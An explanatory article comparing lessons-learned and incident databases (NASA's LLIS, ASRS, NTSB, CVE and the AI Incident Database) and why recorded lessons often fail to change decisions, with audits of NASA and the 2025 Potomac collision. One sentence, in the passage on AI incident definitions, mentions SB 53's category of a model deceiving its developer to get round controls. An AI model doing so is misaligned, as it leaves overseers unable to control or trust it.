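# Lessons-learned databases as models for AI incident repositories

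## What failure databases are and how they are meant to prevent repeats

A failure database is a collection of records about failures and near misses, which an organisation keeps so that people who were not there can avoid repeating them. Aviation, spaceflight and computer security have used such databases for decades. NASA, the US space agency, started its Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) on paper in 1992 and put it online in 1994. NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary and confidential channel for reporting hazards, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of AI failures, opened in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), written by the AIID's designer, names two older systems as inspiration: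 the accident database of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of numbered software flaws.

All of these databases rest on the expectation that a record of one failure will reach someone who is about to repeat it, and that this person will then act differently. Writing the record is only a small part of what has to happen.

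### Lessons, accidents, incidents and near misses

NASA defines a lesson learned as knowledge or understanding gained by experience, according to *NASA* (2002), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The experience may be good, such as a successful test, or bad, such as a mishap. A lesson must also be significant, meaning it has a real or assumed effect on operations; valid, meaning factually correct; and applicable, meaning it identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes failure less likely or reinforces a good result. Applicability is the hardest condition to meet. A bare account of a mishap does not meet it because it doesn't identify anything to do differently.

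Aviation law separates accidents from incidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), an accident occurs when someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. An injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital counts as serious, but a simple fracture of a finger or the nose does not. Dents in the aircraft's skin do not count as substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". McGregor gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them in the process.

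A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The regulation has no separate category for near misses, but the words "could affect" cover them. Operators must immediately notify the NTSB of several kinds of events even if nobody is hurt, including an airliner landing on a taxiway and a runway incursion that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision. They must also file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for a listed incident they have to file one only if the NTSB asks.

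AI has no such settled vocabulary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they disagree on whether harm must occur. The AIID's editors accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act require harm. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, involve harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In the broad sense, an incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did.

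The choice of definition affects what ends up in the database. Harm tends to leave traces outside the organisation where it happened, such as a police report, a lawsuit or a news story, so a database that requires harm can draw on public sources. A near miss leaves few traces, and often only the people on the spot know about it, so the database depends on them to report it. They can describe what stopped the harm, information that records of completed disasters mostly lack. But including near misses means handling more reports and guessing a good deal about how bad things might have been. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report may burden both the people who file reports and the authorities that read them. Two databases with different definitions can also show opposite trends in the same year without either being wrong.

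### From a failure to a prevented repeat

GAO described a generic lessons-learned process with five steps: collect, verify, store, disseminate and reuse. The auditors called dissemination the most important, since lessons do little good unless the people who would benefit receive and use them. Dividing the steps further makes it easier to follow a single failure. Collection requires someone to notice a failure and then report it, and these two tasks face different obstacles. For the reader, dissemination means finding the right entry. After reuse, someone has to confirm that the change was made. The full sequence is then notice, report, check, store, find, apply and confirm.

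In this invented example, a hospital called St Anne's uses an AI tool to draft the summaries that patients take to their family doctors. The tool reads typed notes but skips scanned attachments. One patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter, so the summary omits it. A nurse who happens to know the patient adds the allergy by hand, and nobody is harmed. A second hospital, Northfield, is about to buy a similar tool. A national database of medical AI failures, also invented, already holds 5,000 entries.

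The nurse first has to notice that the tool left out the allergy. If she thinks a colleague made the mistake, she corrects it without reporting it, and none of the 5,000 entries covers scanned attachments. Automated monitoring might well miss the problem too, because the summary reads well. A study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

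Then she has to report it. She needs to know that the database exists, have the time, and not fear blame (ASRS removes details that could identify the person reporting, partly for this reason). If the database accepts only cases of harm, its staff will reject her report.

Somebody must check the report and work out what went wrong, because adding it to the database's 5,000 entries without that work would not make Northfield safer. An entry that reads "AI summary contained an error" is true but nearly useless, and it would fail NASA's test of applicability. A checker who reruns the tool on the scanned letter can write that it ignores scanned attachments, which a buyer can act on.

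How an incident is stored determines which later searches will find it. Some classification schemes for AI incidents sort by cause and others by the resulting harm. If the editor files the St Anne's case under "text-generation error" and Northfield's buyer looks under "medication harm", the buyer will miss it. Weber, Aha and Muñoz-Ávila, in *An Intelligent Lessons Learned Process*, proposed storing each lesson in a form that highlights the conditions for its reuse. For the St Anne's case, the condition would be the use of any tool that drafts clinical text from records containing scans.

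Northfield's buyer must either search for the entry or be sent it without asking. GAO calls these routes "pulled" and "pushed". Weber, Aha and colleagues (2000), in *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems*, described most systems of the time as passive and stand-alone. Such a system only works if the buyer thinks to search before signing the contract. Weber, Aha and Muñoz-Ávila, in *Active Delivery for Lessons Learned Systems*, argued that lessons systems usually fail because they add a new process to people's work instead of being part of the process they are meant to improve. They built lessons into planning software so that relevant ones appeared while the planner was working. At Northfield, the equivalent might be a question about scanned attachments on the standard purchasing form. Their evidence was a software demonstration, which does not prove that the approach works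 in a busy organisation, but their diagnosis is plausible.

Applying the lesson takes authority as well as knowledge. The buyer may read and believe the entry but lack the power to delay the purchase or to make the vendor block any summary with an unread attachment, in which case nothing changes.

Suppose the vendor does announce a fix. To confirm it, someone at Northfield has to give the tool a scanned letter that mentions an allergy and check that the allergy appears in the summary. Perhaps the fix works for uploaded scans but not for faxes. If nobody tests faxes, the database's staff mark the problem as solved, and the tool misses the allergy in the next letter that arrives by fax. If any step fails, Northfield sends a patient home without the warning, even though the database still holds its 5,000 or so entries.

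### Five kinds of system

The older systems and the AIID divide these jobs among different people.

| System | Who writes the entry | Who checks it | Intended readers | Who can order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLIS: internal lessons database | NASA staff, chiefly programme and project managers | Usually the NASA centre concerned, then the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance | NASA programme and project managers | The managers responsible, or NASA's leadership through agency policy |
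| ASRS: confidential reporting channel | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | ASRS analysts | The FAA, airlines, manufacturers, flight crews | The FAA; ASRS cannot |
| NTSB database: official investigations | NTSB investigators | An NTSB office director or the Board's members | Regulators, manufacturers, operators, the public | The FAA, in civil aviation; the NTSB can only recommend |
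| CVE: catalogue of software flaws | An authorised numbering body, often the product's supplier | The numbering body, under common rules; higher bodies settle disputes | Security teams, developers, makers of security tools | The supplier, for its own product; customers usually decide whether to install the fix |
| AIID: archive of press reports | Journalists and other authors; members of the public submit links | AIID editors | Product managers, risk officers, engineers, researchers | The company that builds or runs the system, or a regulator with power over it |

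LLIS is the only one of these systems in which the writer, the reader and the person who can order the change all work for one organisation. The others have to pass lessons from one institution to another, and the NTSB and CVE do this in quite different ways.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency with no power to regulate. *The Investigative Process* describes how its investigators gather facts at the site and from flight logs, maintenance records and interviews. The Board can bring in other organisations as "parties" to an investigation, and with their help it covers about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. Specialists reconstruct the sequence of events, and the team drafts a report with a probable cause, which an office director or the Board's members must approve. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. According to its *Aviation Accident Database & Synopses*,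 the database generally carries a preliminary report within a few days of an accident, and the final account later replaces it.

Many investigations also produce safety recommendations. The Board "can only make recommendations", according to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, and it asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to reply formally in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may accept all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, but must give a timetable for any part accepted and reasons for any part refused. The Board must publish both the recommendation and the reply.

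The Board then tracks its recommendations, of which it has issued more than 13,000 since 1967. Each one stays open until the Board assigns it one of several closing codes, which the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines. Three recommendations from 2023, for example, followed a crash that killed all ten people aboard after part of the tail's trim mechanism unscrewed in flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the Board closed them on 15 April 2026, having judged the actions of the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, adequate. Of the five systems, the Board's is the clearest example of the confirming step. Its weakness is that the code for acceptable action requires a response from the recipient indicating that the work is complete, but the code's definition mentions no inspection.

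CVE records flaws in products, whether or not they have harmed anyone. Its glossary, quoted in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited" to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers and write the records. Many are suppliers describing flaws in their own products, and the authority whose remit fits best gets the first chance to assign a number. Suppliers know their own code best, but they may also have the most reason to play a flaw down. If an unwilling supplier is not itself a numbering authority, the person who found the flaw can apply to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as the programme's secretariat, which will accept the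 request if it judges the claim unique and valid.

The number lets a researcher, a supplier and a customer be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) add severity scores and details of the affected products. Many disclosure policies also delay publication while the supplier develops a fix, so the fix can be ready by the time the entry appears. Thousands of separate customers then still have to install it.

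### Counting entries and measuring uptake

Size is the easiest thing to measure about a failure database, but growth is hard to interpret. A rising count may reflect more failures, a greater willingness to report them, a looser definition of failure or a successful appeal for submissions. The count also covers only the first half of the sequence, up to storage.

Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the CVE programme had published over 67,000 new records that year by mid-September. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the programme, was by then calling for a "Quality Era" to follow the "Growth Era". Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype told Starks that he would believe in it once he could see improvement in the data and "in the decisions that data enables". Better records should make good decisions easier but don't guarantee them,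 because even a complete and accurate record can go unread.

Uptake is the use of recorded lessons by the people whose decisions those lessons should change. One can measure it by asking how many of the intended readers consulted the database before a decision and how many found an entry that applied, or by tracing changes in designs, contracts and procedures back to particular entries. The NTSB's codes can be used for some of this tracing, but a simple count of closed recommendations would overstate uptake, because "closed" also covers cases where the recipient refused to act and the Board gave up, and cases where no reply ever came. The codes also don't cover cases where an engineer reads a report and changes a design without being asked.

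A fall in repeated failures would be even better evidence, but it is hard to attribute. McGregor credits aviation's habit of examining its own failures with part of its safety record, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Aircraft and training improved over the same decades, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the databases. Attribution is even harder when failures are rare. A year without a missed allergy at Northfield might only mean that no scanned letter mentioned a patient's allergy. The remaining option is to ask the databases' readers, as GAO's auditors did at NASA in 2001 when they sent a questionnaire to the agency's programme and project managers.

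## NASA's Lessons Learned Information System and why managers did not use it

The questionnaire followed the loss of two spacecraft. On 23 September 1999 the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA had spent $75 million developing, burned up in the Martian atmosphere because its navigation software used English units instead of metric ones. On 3 December NASA lost the $113 million Mars Polar Lander as it tried to land. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs had probably generated false touchdown signals as they unfolded, which shut the engines down too early.

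The investigators had no data from the descent because the lander could not transmit any. GAO pointed out that NASA had already learned from the failure of an earlier probe, Mars Observer, that it needed such data at critical moments. The data would have helped explain the loss, though it would not have saved the lander. In a study that GAO cites, RAND called NASA's failure to apply its earlier lessons a significant source of error. Under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy, NASA was running about three times as many projects with fewer staff, so many managers had little experience of their own to draw on.

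NASA's Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) was meant to let managers draw on other people's experience. By 2001 it held more than 900 lessons, and NASA directed managers to consult it before major milestones and to submit significant lessons promptly. Once a lesson had passed its initial reviews, nobody checked again whether it was still correct or relevant. The system cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year to run, and its administrator had several other duties. NASA counted visits and searches but did not track how often anyone applied a lesson.

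### What managers told GAO

In June and July 2001, GAO invited all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers to complete an online questionnaire and received 115 usable responses (60%). The respondents' fields of work matched those of the whole group fairly well, but the managers who did not respond may have been the ones least interested in lessons learned.

According to GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), 27% of managers did not know LLIS existed. Only 23% had submitted a lesson in the previous two years. About 45% remembered searching the system in that time, but 17.5%, about 20 people, had applied a lesson they found there.

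The managers learned from other people's work mainly through engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. These channels worked well within a programme or centre, but the managers knew much less about lessons from other centres, which LLIS was supposed to provide. When asked about NASA's lessons systems in general, 58% said they could seldom get the right lesson at the right time.

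Some of the obstacles were attitudes that a better search engine would not have changed. Managers worried that describing a failure would make them look incompetent, and one wrote that "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". Others doubted that the lessons were worth much, and 39% thought that applying them did only a little or somewhat to make missions more effective.

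### A longer procedure with little to show for it

NASA broadly accepted GAO's recommendations, which included easier searching, rewards for sharing lessons and a way to measure whether these efforts worked. Progress was slow. NASA had already spent about $135,000 designing a better LLIS before abandoning the project. In April 2002 a NASA team drafted a plan to deliver information to project staff as they made critical decisions, but the agency never finalised it. *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002), an entry added to LLIS that October, recorded that project managers were presenting their lessons informally and that these never reached the system.

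In March 2005 NASA issued a more elaborate procedure. Employees submitted lessons to a committee at their centre, or the committee identified them itself. The committee checked each lesson, with a specialist's help if necessary, and wrote a recommendation. The centre's data manager then obtained clearance on export controls, patents, legal matters and public affairs. A data manager at headquarters reviewed the result, and a curator uploaded it. The procedure also required staff to incorporate the recommendations into NASA's documents and training, so that engineers could benefit from a lesson without opening LLIS.

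The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of all 32 NASA flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and 28 replied. Sixteen had used the system on their projects, but only 6 of those 16 found it useful. Of the 28, 12 had contributed lessons and 10 knew of the rule requiring them to. The last figure may make the managers look more negligent than they were, because 11 of the 28 worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, and mainly followed JPL's own lessons process.

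The number of entries was a misleading measure of the system's health. It rose from 23 in 2009 to 94 in 2010, but 78 of the 94 came from the Kennedy Space Center and concerned a single programme, the Space Shuttle.

| Year | All new entries | Without Kennedy's 78 Shuttle entries | JPL's entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2007 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| 2008 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2009 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
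| 2010 | 94 | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 178 | 100 | 57 |

JPL supplied 57 of the 100 lessons that were not Shuttle entries. The nine other centres and headquarters together supplied 43 in five years, an average of less than one each per year.

Headquarters funding doesn't explain JPL's lead. For fiscal years 2008 to 2010, headquarters gave JPL $70,000 for LLIS work and the Glenn Research Center roughly $470,000. JPL contributed 35 lessons in that period and Glenn contributed 5. That works out to $2,000 a lesson at JPL and $94,000 at Glenn, but this is not a fair measure of efficiency, because Glenn's money also paid for knowledge sharing across the agency and JPL added funds of its own. Still, a larger grant from headquarters was apparently not enough to produce more lessons. Following the procedure was not enough either, since Glenn was one of only two centres out of ten, along with JPL, that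 fully complied with it.

### Why managers stayed away

The most common complaint in both surveys was that LLIS contained nothing relevant, or that relevant lessons were too hard to find. One official told GAO that reviewing the database for a project took about two weeks. Several managers in 2012 said that their spacecraft were unique, so lessons from other projects did not apply. This argument is more convincing for a particular component than for the way people design and test a spacecraft. RAND found that the causes of the two Mars losses had already appeared in several other space programmes.

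Managers were also short of time. One told the Inspector General's auditors that recording lessons was "essentially unfunded scope" in projects already struggling with their budgets and schedules. This helps explain Glenn's figures. Headquarters was paying for lessons staff at the centres, but the people who had the lessons worked on projects with no hours set aside for writing them down.

NASA made this worse by letting projects wait until the end to record their lessons. Its rules of 2002 and 2005 called for recording lessons throughout a project, such as at major milestones. From 2007 they required managers to analyse and archive lessons only when a project closed. By then a spacecraft might have had several managers, and the last one might know little about mistakes in the early design. Teams also broke up soon after launch. In 2009 the Chief Engineer, whose office oversaw LLIS, and NASA's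 safety chief sent a letter urging teams to hold workshops as soon as they finished a major piece of work, but the formal rule did not change. The Chief Engineer later acknowledged that the letter had brought no measurable improvement.

The 2007 rules also dropped any explicit requirement to use LLIS during a project. Managers were already neglecting the system in 2001, when the rules were stricter, so this change can't be the main cause, although the auditors gave it considerable weight. Even when managers are required to search the system, they may not learn anything from it. One manager reported finding nothing useful in LLIS, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box."

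The last problem arose after a lesson had entered the database. Six of the ten centres did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, and five did not use a committee to pass them to the centre's corrective action system. At most centres, a lesson therefore depended on somebody looking for it. Engineers have to follow a standard whether or not they have time to search for lessons, so a lesson that changes the standard reaches even those who have never heard of LLIS.

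### What JPL did differently

JPL had a lessons procedure by 1984, eight years before LLIS began on paper. JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) describes the procedure. Staff drew candidate lessons from the laboratory's existing problem and failure reports, so busy engineers did not have to start from a blank form. They rejected lessons about technology that was going out of use. A steering group with a member from every technical division supported the work. JPL sent finished lessons to the project engineers and managers concerned. It also deleted entries that no longer applied, whereas LLIS in 2001 kept everything.

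NASA's Lessons Learned Information System includes a lesson from Mars Observer. The spacecraft's builders had reused designs from Earth-orbiting spacecraft without always testing whether they would survive a three-year journey between planets. The entry recommends a formal review comparing a design's old and new uses. Any project that plans to reuse hardware or software can apply this, even if its spacecraft is unusual. JPL approved the lesson a week after an employee submitted it.

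Failure reports did not capture every lesson. NASA's *Schedule a Lessons Learned Debriefing at Each Major Project Milestone* (2010), another LLIS entry, records that most of JPL's candidate lessons were by then coming through informal channels. JPL had therefore begun asking projects to prepare a lessons briefing before each major review. The first briefing, from the WISE space telescope project, gave JPL information about launch preparations that it probably would not have obtained otherwise.

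JPL also linked its lessons to its engineering standards. KMWorld's profile *David Oberhettinger* notes that the laboratory's Chief Knowledge Officer chaired its Lessons Learned Committee and managed its Engineering Standards Office, so he could consider whether a new lesson required a change to a standard. In *The NASA Employee as a "Knowledge Champion"*, Oberhettinger (2014) told colleagues that ordinary staff, not the knowledge officer, managed knowledge. JPL (2025) still issues its design principles as a formal requirement, and the eleventh revision took effect in October 2025.

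JPL is a good model for collecting lessons, but the evidence that it was better than other centres at using them is much weaker. The audit compared what centres put into LLIS and how well they followed the procedure, not how often their engineers applied a lesson. JPL was also the lead centre for the two spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its lessons system was then about 15 years old, but the Polar Lander's designers still omitted the descent data whose importance Mars Observer had shown.

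### Was LLIS worth the money?

By fiscal year 2011 NASA was spending $782,000 a year on LLIS activities, and the auditors questioned whether this was prudent. The Chief Engineer replied that the benefits of sharing lessons were hard to quantify but that, judging by the monthly usage figures, the spending was worthwhile.

The Chief Engineer's position is stronger than it first appears. Developing the Climate Orbiter cost as much as funding LLIS for about 96 years at the 2011 rate, ignoring inflation, so the system was a bargain if it helped to prevent even one such loss. Usage figures can't establish whether it did. NASA has said the database attracts thousands of visitors a month, but the public can search it, and the visitors include people from education and manufacturing. The managers of NASA's own spacecraft may therefore have used it very little. GAO had recommended objective measures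 of effectiveness ten years earlier, and without them the Chief Engineer and his critics were both partly guessing.

Some managers said they were sharing lessons, but not through LLIS. One team applied what it had learned to the next satellite in the same series. Another published technical reports. A third spoke at NASA's Masters Forum and its annual Project Management Challenge seminar, because its manager thought LLIS was "just not an effective tool". So low use of LLIS does not mean that NASA's managers learned nothing from each other, and a seminar lets listeners ask questions, which a database entry doesn't. But passing a lesson along a series of satellites doesn't help a team at another centre. Only about 20% of NASA's managers attended the Project Management Challenge, and NASA announced in February 2012 that it was ending the seminar.

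### Delivering a lesson at the moment of decision

Other organizations had similar difficulties. *Intelligent lessons learned systems* (Weber et al., 2001) surveyed lessons-learned systems in companies, governments and armed forces. It attributed their poor results to their separation from everyday work and to the storage of lessons as free text. *Considerations for Implementing an Organizational Lessons Learned Process* (Fosshage, 2013), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, counts a "lesson identified" as learned only when other people share and apply it.

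Weber and colleagues listed four assumptions behind most passive databases: that decision-makers have time to search, know where to look, can use the search software and will interpret the results correctly. GAO's survey casts doubt on at least the first three at NASA. Weber and colleagues also interviewed military officers, civilian employees and contractors, and gathered that potential users considered most military lessons databases useless.

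They designed their planning software to spare users these demands. In their example, an officer is planning to evacuate civilians from a dangerous country and chooses a commercial airport as a staging base. One stored lesson comes from an earlier operation, in which military flights overloaded the airport's civilian controllers. The officer's choice matches the conditions attached to that lesson, so the software displays it and suggests adding tasks to assign military air traffic controllers and transport them to the base. The officer can accept or ignore the advice, and doesn't need to suspect that a relevant lesson exists in order to see it.

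This would address several of the NASA managers' complaints, but it takes more work than a searchable archive. Someone has to turn each free-text lesson into conditions that software can match, and people have to plan in software that can recognise those conditions. Poor matching would also give people too many irrelevant warnings. When asked how to improve LLIS, one NASA manager warned that "Too much data inhibits information."

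Ford achieved something similar with simpler technology, according to GAO. Each of its plants had to raise productivity by 5% a year, and the company's database contained tested ways to do so. A designated engineer at every plant received new entries and submitted the plant's own. Managers used the database because it helped them meet a target they already had. NASA's managers also had cost and schedule targets, but most saw LLIS as one more demand on their time.

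### LLIS after 2012

In response to the audit, NASA agreed to appoint an agency-wide Chief Knowledge Officer, as its safety advisory panel had also recommended. That officer, Hoffman, described the new knowledge policy in *The Governance of Knowledge at NASA* (2014) as a federated arrangement, not a top-down mandate. Every centre and mission directorate now had to have its own knowledge officer. *Ames Research Center Knowledge Management Policy* (2018) records that NASA also cancelled the 2005 lessons procedure. NASA replaced it with an agency-wide policy, which it revised in *Knowledge Policy for Programs and Projects* (2019).

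Giving the centres more responsibility fits the evidence from JPL, whose local system had long been the most reliable source of lessons. It also leaves more to local choice. NASA's *Advice for Building a KM Plan* (2018), a knowledge management guide for project teams, suggests several possible activities, including consulting LLIS, reading case studies and attending forums.

LLIS still exists. NASA (2018) lists the public version in the US government's data catalogue, in an entry it last modified in April 2025. In September 2026 NASA's *Lessons Learned* page still described LLIS as the agency's "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons from its programmes and projects, and NASA's *Knowledge Management* page made the Chief Knowledge Officer and other knowledge staff responsible for maintaining it. Sometime after GAO's survey, NASA also began sending automatic notices of new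 lessons to users who had registered an interest in a subject. These save only registered users from searching, and they arrive when NASA publishes a lesson, which may be years before the reader needs it.

NASA now divides the work into collecting, recording, disseminating and applying lessons, and it calls applying them crucial. Its page lists updates to checklists, handbooks and formal policy as ways to apply a lesson. The page doesn't include how many managers consult LLIS or how many standards have changed because of it, so it is unclear whether a survey today would find more than 6 satisfied users among 28 managers.

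## The Aviation Safety Reporting System and the limits of good reporting

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the segment where that altitude applied and flew into the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the ASRS newsletter, traces the origin of ASRS to this crash.

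The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their certificates, so it was asking people to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* quotes the FAA's conclusion that if NASA received and analysed the reports instead, reporters would stay anonymous and more information would come in. NASA took over in April 1976. Its researchers could understand the reports and had no power to punish anyone over them.

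### From a report to an alert

A pilot who has, say, strayed into restricted airspace can describe the event on a form, online or on paper. The FAA offers two protections in return. It will not use the report in enforcement, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still make a finding against the pilot, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions:

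- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in any enforcement action in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report promptly. NASA's project managers had no such reason to write for LLIS.

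Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are mainly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. The analysts look for hazards that call for an alert, group reports of the same event and decide which ones need full analysis. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details. ASRS then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof for the waiver. The analysts remove identifying details, code the record and add it to a public database, and ASRS destroys the original. This protects the reporter's identity but prevents later follow-up questions, so analysts have to make any calls before then.

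By the end of 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. In April 2026 NASA put the totals at over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. Many of the other reports describe the same event as another report, or a slip that no airport or manufacturer could have prevented. Some of these still reach readers through the monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. That is a far larger audience than LLIS seems to have had among the managers it was meant for.

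One alert concerned a patch of concrete beside a runway at Los Angeles International Airport. A pilot reported that it looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so a crew might turn onto it and run off the runway. In January 2023 ASRS sent a notice to the airport's manager. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a road tunnel and could not be removed, and that the existing yellow "X" met the standards, but it promised to repaint the "X", make it bigger and move it closer to the runway.

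ASRS could not insist on any of this, and the airport only promised a fix in its reply. Someone would have to inspect the "X" to confirm that the fix was made.

It is harder to tell who uses the database. From 2014 to 2023, ASRS staff ran 58 tailored searches for the FAA, 43 for airlines and 1 for an aircraft manufacturer. Many people probably search the online version instead. It handles over 2,000 queries a month, but that figure measures uptake no better than the visitor counts for LLIS do.

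### Why the reports cannot yield an accident rate

Suppose pilots at one airport have 200 near misses in a year and report 10% of them. The next year they have 100 and report 30%. Reports rise from 20 to 30 even though near misses have halved. ASRS cannot correct for this because it doesn't know either percentage. Reporting is voluntary, and the waiver gives more encouragement to a pilot who fears a penalty than to one who merely saw something odd.

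Calculating a rate also requires a count of flights. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is very weak evidence about the risk per flight. The waiver does not cover accidents, which the NTSB investigates separately.

Charles Billings, who led the creation of ASRS at NASA, thought its value lay in "careful study of the narratives submitted" (quoted in Koteskey), not in counting reports. A single report can show that a hazard exists, as the one from Los Angeles did, but establishing how common the hazard is requires other data. The FAA had plenty of both reports and other data for the airport where the worst recent accident in the United States happened.

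### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

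The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and closer if it drifted over the water. Controllers therefore relied on helicopter crews to see the jets and stay clear. That night the helicopter's crew twice said they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB found that they did not know a collision was coming.

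Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls over the Potomac River for years before the midair collision. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists what each reporting system contained.

| System | Who reports | Period | Close calls near the airport | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Airline pilots, voluntarily | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines; pooled data for members of an FAA sharing programme |
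| Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) | Controllers, voluntarily | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | The FAA and the sharing programme |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers, by rule | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | The FAA and the sharing programme |
| Near Midair Collision System | Pilots and controllers | Jan 1987 – Mar 2021 | 30, not all involving helicopters | The public until 2021, then the FAA |
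| ASRS | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army safety system | Army personnel; near misses voluntarily | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |

Adding these figures could count the same event more than once, because several people can report one event to more than one system. Of the 60 aircraft in the 30 near mid-air collisions, only 5 are recorded as helicopters and 26 are unidentified. The ASRS figure covers the searchable database, which omits reports that analysts did not select for full coding.

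ASRS held fewer reports than some of the other systems, but its reports were informative. One from July 2015 described a near miss between a helicopter and a plane circling to land on runway 33. The jet in the 2025 collision was also circling to land on that runway. In April 2024 a pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and asked for better separation. Other reports described helicopters flying above their permitted height and a single controller handling both helicopters and planes. Both conditions were present on the night of the collision.

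Radar had recorded far more encounters than people had reported. Between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Most of these were probably not near collisions, since a mile is a long way if the crews can see each other. But in 85 cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. (The match with the 85 pilot reports is a coincidence.) A separate radar analysis found 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025.

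### Who reviewed the data and why they missed the pattern

Committees of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviewed the voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and the FAA's air traffic organisation reviewed the mandatory ones. MITRE analysed pooled data for the sharing programme, which had more than 250 members by 2024. The FAA told ABC News that ASRS was "one of many data sources" it used to find system-level risks. None of these reviews identified an unusual risk of collision between planes and helicopters at Reagan National.

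The pooled analysis combined all the traffic at each airport, so it was too coarse to single out a conflict with helicopters on one route. It also relied heavily on cockpit collision-avoidance alarms that instruct pilots to climb or descend. During a descent, the system suppresses these alarms below 900 feet because too many would be false. Encounters on the last stretch of the approach to runway 33 were therefore largely missing from the data. From February 2020 to February 2025, Reagan National had 13.9 of these alarms per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so by this measure it was safer than average.

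The FAA had a better tool, which scanned radar data for aircraft that were close together and closing fast. It flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. NTSB chairwoman Homendy testified to Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions. The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events, and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. That was the wrong test, because a crew could follow the rules on visual separation and still come dangerously close to a jet.

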